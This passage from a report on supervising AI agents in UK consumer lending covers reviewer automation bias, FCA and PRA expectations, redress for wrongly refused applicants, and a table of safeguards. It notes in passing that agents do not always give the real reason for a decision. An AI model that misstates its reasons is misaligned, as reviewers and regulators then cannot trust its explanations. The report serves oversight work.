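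A later hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), had similar results. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from every group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some could be swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

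Neither experiment reproduces a bank's working conditions. An underwriter may know her products better than a participant knows an invented task, but she may also have less time per case and a manager who expects her to keep up. The results are still strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer will remove an agent's bias. They also suggest that making the recommendations fairer does more good than adding a reviewer to a biased system.

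This weakens the case for approval before a decision at least as much as the case for review afterwards. A person who approves one application at a time can't see a pattern across applicants. A refusal based on 40% debt looks reasonable for the courier, as it would for each of 250 people with misread incomes. An analyst who compares hundreds of completed cases can see that such people do badly. But a later reviewer who reads single files, with the agent's decision and reasons at the top, is likely to feel the same pull towards agreement. She may be especially likely to agree if the stated reason is plausible, even though agents don't always give the real reason for a decision.

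A bank can test how independent its reviewers are by planting recommendations that it knows to be wrong, using invented applications so that no one is affected. If reviewers reject 35 of 100 of these recommendations, they catch about 35% of such errors, give or take nine percentage points. Agreement rates alone don't measure independence, because reviewers who accept 98% of recommendations may be careless, or the agent may be right 98% of the time.

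Another approach is to hide the agent's recommendation from reviewers in a random half of cases until they have recorded their own decision. If they refuse 40% of minority applicants when they can't see the recommendation and 45% when they can, the agent is shifting their decisions. Detecting a difference that small takes about 1,530 minority applicants in each half, but detecting a larger one would take far fewer. Recording a decision first may also make reviewers more independent, though it takes longer because they have to assess the file from the beginning.

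### Findings that lead to no action

The FCA's July review is the best recent evidence that firms can collect data on harm without doing much about it. The review covered monitoring in general, not AI specifically, at firms of various sizes across several sectors. Some firms had a great deal of management information, such as complaint figures and response times, but couldn't show how it affected a decision or improved anything for customers. Others relied mainly on lagging indicators, which show harm only after it has happened.

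The FCA wanted evidence of every step, from identifying a problem to confirming that the solution worked. According to CMS, the weakest firms stopped partway. Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the review lists insufficient testing of fixes as a common weakness. Boards often reviewed reports without challenging them. The summaries say only that "some" or "many" firms had these failings, so they can't be used to estimate how often monitoring changes nothing.

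The review found limited evidence of how outcomes differed between groups of customers, including vulnerable ones. Some firms also treated everyone they considered vulnerable as one group, without separating people in poor health from those with little money or those going through a difficult event such as a bereavement. An average for such a mixed group can hide large differences within it. For example, if 5% of 1,000 vulnerable customers receive bad service, the rate could be 3% among the 900 with low savings and 23% among the 100 who were recently bereaved.

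Better firms acted on what they found. CMS describes a provider of high-risk products that looked for customers whose net deposits were large compared with their declared income, a sign that they might be borrowing to trade. It checked on their welfare and closed some accounts. The firm with the fast chat service had its chatbot look for keywords that suggested vulnerability and pass those cases to a specialist team for priority treatment. However, keywords can miss vulnerable customers. A customer who writes "my husband always did the banking" may be recently widowed but use no word on the list, so the firm should have people read some of the conversations that the chatbot did not escalate.

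Some firms used AI to predict whether letters and messages would confuse particular groups of customers, then compared the predictions with tests on people. The comparison has to cover each group separately, as with an automated grader.

The FCA has reached similar conclusions about vulnerable customers elsewhere. According to Financial Institutions News, it praised firms that tracked vulnerable customers' outcomes separately, as well as "tell-us-once" systems, in which a customer explains her needs once and the firm makes the necessary adjustments in later dealings. It criticised initiatives that produced no evidence of what had changed. An AI agent makes a tell-us-once system easier to run because it can read a note about a customer's hearing loss before every conversation, but also riskier because the same note could influence a later decision about her credit.

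To follow up properly on the misread incomes, the bank would put a manager in charge and set a deadline. It would correct the tool, rerun the stored statements to find everyone affected, reopen their applications and tell them why. According to CMS, the responses that the FCA considered good practice included reopening cases, contacting affected customers and correcting errors. If the bank only corrected the tool, it would protect future applicants but leave the 250 earlier ones with the wrong result.

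The bank then has to check that the repair worked. It could run the same stored cases through the old and corrected versions and have an employee check the incomes by hand. Within days, the bank could learn whether the new version counts the missing payments and whether it now misreads other people's payments. This is a better test than approval rates, which may recover by chance after an unusually bad month.

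### The FCA's October examples and the pressure to act

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, focusing on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The regulator does not plan AI-specific rules, but firms had found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied, and a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year (LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026)). The FCA drew its examples from AI Live Testing, supervision and discussions with the industry.

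FCA guidance makes clear that a firm can't delegate follow-up to its AI supplier. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator saw a risk of "overreliance" on these companies. If a supplier replaces a model and approvals for one group fall, the bank itself must notice, reopen the cases and pay any compensation. A bank that has only the supplier's assurances may not know which customers to contact.

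Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, thinks the guidance matters most where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. That priority is sensible for checking credit decisions, but it could lead firms to neglect small failures in customer service. Losing a $40 refund may cause some customers to miss a rent payment, even if it is trivial to others.

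The examples may have more force than guidance usually does. Lawyers expect the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over AI failings that it detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. The problems therefore seem widespread, but the number of firms gives little indication of how serious they are or how many customers they affected. LawFuel's article, from the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready.

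In November the FCA added its statement on agents, which says that firms must communicate transparently with consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). Transparency makes redress easier to obtain, because a customer who knows that an agent read her bank statements has a reason to ask what income it recorded.

Regulators can act only on problems they know about. The Mills review envisages that firms will move from sending the FCA periodic returns towards continuous reporting, with AI agents helping to sort the data. The FCA could then notice a sudden change months earlier. But Slaughter and May question whether supervisors have the capacity to keep pace with the technology. Faster reporting would also produce more warnings to investigate.

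### How a prudential supervisor's expectations differ

Britain's other main financial regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), is part of the Bank of England and supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The FCA's responsibilities, by contrast, include consumer protection, according to Addleshaw Goddard's comparison of the regulators' approaches to AI.

The PRA's principles on model risk (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Those banks must keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, monitor their performance and restrict or adjust those that perform poorly. The principles put more weight on checks before use than the FCA's July review does, and they make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system of controls.

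A bank could satisfy one set of expectations and fail the other. Wrongly refusing good borrowers barely threatens a bank's solvency, so a validator who looked mainly for unexpected losses could pass an agent that misread the courier's income. A firm could also track its customers' outcomes closely but learn only from their complaints that nobody had tested a new tool properly. For a lending agent, the obvious way to combine the two is to add customers' outcomes, broken down by group, to the validation before launch and after each change.

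In the US, SR 26-2 describes similar validation and monitoring but excludes AI agents, so banks have more to decide for themselves. An American lender could still follow the PRA's sequence of checks, but it would have to add the search for affected customers, because guidance on model risk is mainly about protecting the bank.

### Safeguards before, during and after a decision

No single check covers every failure, and several checks depend on others. For example, human approval is of little use until the bank has tested its reviewers.

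| When | Safeguard | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Paired tests of the whole system, repeated at each update | A name, neighbourhood or way of writing changes the decision |
| Before | Release to a few customers, with employees checking the agent's work against original documents | A serious fault reaches every customer at once |
| Before | A team ready to take over, and a written level of error that triggers suspension | The bank finds a fault but can't do without the agent |
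| During | A person's approval for refusals that the bank could not later put right | Compensation comes too late, as with a lost house purchase |
| During | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's | People accept biased advice |
| During | A log that starts with the first enquiry, supplemented by test customers | The agent discourages people or steers them away before they apply |
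| During | A route to an employee and a channel without AI | Customers never get a useful answer |
| After | Continuous comparison of outcomes by group | Bias appears or grows after launch |
| After | Calls to a random sample of customers | Harmed customers don't complain |
| After | A search of stored records for everyone affected, followed by reopened cases and compensation | Only people who complain receive redress |
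| After | A named manager, a deadline and a retest for each finding | The bank reports a problem but does not solve it |
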